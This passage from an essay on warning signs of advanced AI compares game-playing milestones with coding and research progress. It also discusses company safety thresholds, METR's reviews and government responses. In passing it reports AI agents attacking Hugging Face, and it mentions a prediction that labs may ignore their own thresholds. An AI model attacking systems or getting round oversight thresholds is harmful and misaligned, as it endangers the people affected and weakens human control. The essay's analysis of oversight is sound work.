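The letter is also the closest thing so far to the alarm Yudkowsky described. In 2022, a forum user had asked who was supposed to sound the alarm. Four years later, more than a thousand people building the technology signed this public warning together, so none had to worry about being the only one to look foolish. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed.

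The signatories' request doesn't meet Yudkowsky's full definition of a fire alarm, because they asked for the option to slow down and did not claim that everyone should now act as if AGI were imminent. They acted on what they could already see at work, most of which the public could not see, and needed no new milestone.

In his September essay, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to build the next generation of AI across the industry and because of the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Korean forum post *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026). California argues in its lawsuit against OpenAI that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

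It is less clear what prompted the federal government's response. On 29 September, President Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The White House set deadlines for it in early December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord came two months after the break-in and the employees' letter, and in the same month as Amodei's essay. Any of these could have contributed, but the timing can't show which did.

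Polls from the autumn have the same problem, because a single poll can't separate the effect of the break-in from that of four years of chatbots, news stories and worries about jobs. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of American adults held that view and only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September poll in which 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. People can also tell a pollster they are concerned without having to act on it, and those who agree that AI is developing too fast may want quite different things done about it.

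These responses were mostly about safeguards and slowing down, whereas AlphaGo had encouraged China's government to speed up. The break-in was visibly harmful, and the signatories described automated research as a risk. This harm and risk may have mattered more than how impressive the break-in or the research was.

### Whether games gave earlier warning

The timeline below sets the main game results beside progress elsewhere and the reactions to it. It includes two results by general models, ARC-AGI-3 and the Ender Dragon, because someone watching games for warnings would have noticed them.

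| Date | Games | Other AI progress | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | | PaLM | LessWrong user calls for an alarm, then retracts |
| June 2022 | VPT makes a diamond pickaxe | | Jokes in the gaming press |
| November 2022 | | ChatGPT | Concern in polls rises over the next nine months |
| January to May 2023 | DreamerV3 finds diamonds without recordings | Bing Chat, GPT-4 | Open letter and extinction statement |
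| July 2025 | | Gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad | |
| September to November 2025 | Dreamer 4, Game-TARS, SIMA 2 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max completes software tasks of over two hours | |
| January 2026 | NitroGen | | |
| May 2026 | | Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's merged code | |
| July 2026 | | Break-in at Hugging Face | "Pacing the Frontier" |
| August 2026 | | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development | |
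| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | | Amodei's essay, White House accord |
| October 2026 | Gemini agents kill the Ender Dragon | OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks | 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast |
| November 2026 | | METR finds that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed | California sues OpenAI |
| December 2026 | Lumine 2 finishes two big-budget games | | Deadlines under the White House accord |

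In 2022, game-playing AI was arguably ahead of language models at carrying out a long series of actions. VPT usually made an iron pickaxe in Minecraft within ten minutes, while ChatGPT's first model succeeded only half the time on software tasks that take a person 36 seconds. The comparison favours VPT, which had practised its one task at great length, but people looking for signs of this ability had some reason to look at Minecraft.

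Coding then quickly overtook it. CivAI puts GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025, at 2 hours and 42 minutes. That is 270 times as long as 36 seconds, or about eight doublings in three years, one every four and a half months. In 2026, according to Anthropic, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Dreamer 4, released two months before GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, failed to make an iron pickaxe in most of its hour-long attempts. It faced harder conditions than VPT, but anyone who followed only Minecraft results would have seen little sign of how fast AI was improving at long tasks.

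They would also have missed a general acceleration in AI progress. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one index and finds that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI connects this with models that reason before they answer and with laboratories' growing use of reinforcement learning. No similar change is visible in the Minecraft results, which are few and hard to compare with one another.

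Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. AISafety.info's example of a possible fire alarm was this result, but people didn't treat it as one. The result came more than a year before any AI finished *Minecraft* or *Cyberpunk 2077*. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of new mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, but many of the proofs came with formal versions that a computer can check.

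Progress has been uneven within research too. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) finds changes in the discovery of mathematical results and software vulnerabilities, but no appreciable acceleration in the public record of improvements to algorithms. The paper describes this as a puzzle, because one team had recently advanced the state of the art on all five optimisation problems it tried, at trivial cost. Progress inside companies may be faster than the public record shows. Either way, someone watching a single field could easily have been misled, even if that field was not games.

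General models also reached some of the hardest goals in games before models trained on gameplay did. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people to work out an unfamiliar game, even once it could solve one. GPT-6 Astra disproved this in September. Three months later, Lumine 2's developers still listed learning during play among the model's main weaknesses.

Whether games led or trailed therefore depends on the milestone. Someone who decided to act when an AI first found a diamond would have had their signal in 2021 or 2022, before ChatGPT. That early signal meant very little, because many different methods can find a diamond. Someone who chose a harder milestone after reading about VPT, such as an agent that finishes a big-budget game using only the screen, keyboard and mouse, would have waited until 1 December 2026. By then, ChatGPT was four years old, agents had attacked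 a real company, and Claude was leading about a quarter of the research at one of the world's top laboratories.

One correct early lesson from VPT was that a model can learn to act by imitating people and then improve through practice. But GPT-3 had already shown in 2020 how much a model could learn by imitating text, and the forecasters who reached the right conclusion mostly based it on language models.

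### Thresholds that companies set in advance

Several AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe levels of capability and what the company will do if a model reaches them. These frameworks come closest to the purpose-built alarm Grace recommended, because the company chooses the threshold before anyone knows when a model will reach it.

Anthropic's framework has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that a July 2026 version sets two conditions. The company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI was contributing much to research. It must also be plausible that AI caused the increase, rather than, say, more computing power. This is a good thing to measure, because it is the process that many people fear rather than a stand-in such as a game.

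People could not agree on whether progress had reached the threshold. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

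In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic told investors in a filing that same week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which she thought it had already met.

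The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical importance, and METR's later range of 1.5 to 2.8 is far too wide to show whether the true figure is above or below 2. The choice of baseline may matter more. Epoch AI's index suggests that progress had already become almost twice as fast in 2024. Measured against the slower years before that, an acceleration of 1.9 would be closer to 3.6, though this is a very rough estimate because it multiplies figures from different data. A precise number was meant to prevent arguments about whether it was time to act, but here it mostly led to arguments about how to calculate it.

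Outsiders can't settle the question because they can't see most of the evidence. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable and will apply to nearly any alarm based on AI research, because the details that would convince outsiders that AI is speeding up research may also help competitors speed up theirs. Giving an outside reviewer private access partly solves the problem, though METR can publish only what Anthropic allows. METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic, and METR (2026) judged in May that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was low.

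Tests of AI research ability are also becoming less informative. A blog review of the company's August document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, so models now score too well for the tests to distinguish between them. CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research, has also saturated, with scores rising from about 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

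A company can also change its own rules. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the August document, Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that a laboratory would alter or otherwise ignore a threshold if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless. He expected laboratories to be more careful if a model was obviously dangerous but hadn't technically crossed a threshold. If he is right, the company's judgement at the time matters more than the threshold, which advance commitments are supposed to prevent.

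Thresholds can still lead a company to act. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments because of preliminary evidence that the model might have "critical" cyber capabilities under the company's framework. OpenAI reported that the computing power its researchers used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, but that use by other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

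Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The alarm worked as designed for one model but hardly changed how much training the company did. Competitors did not have to do even that much, and the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" said they had gone to the government because every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.
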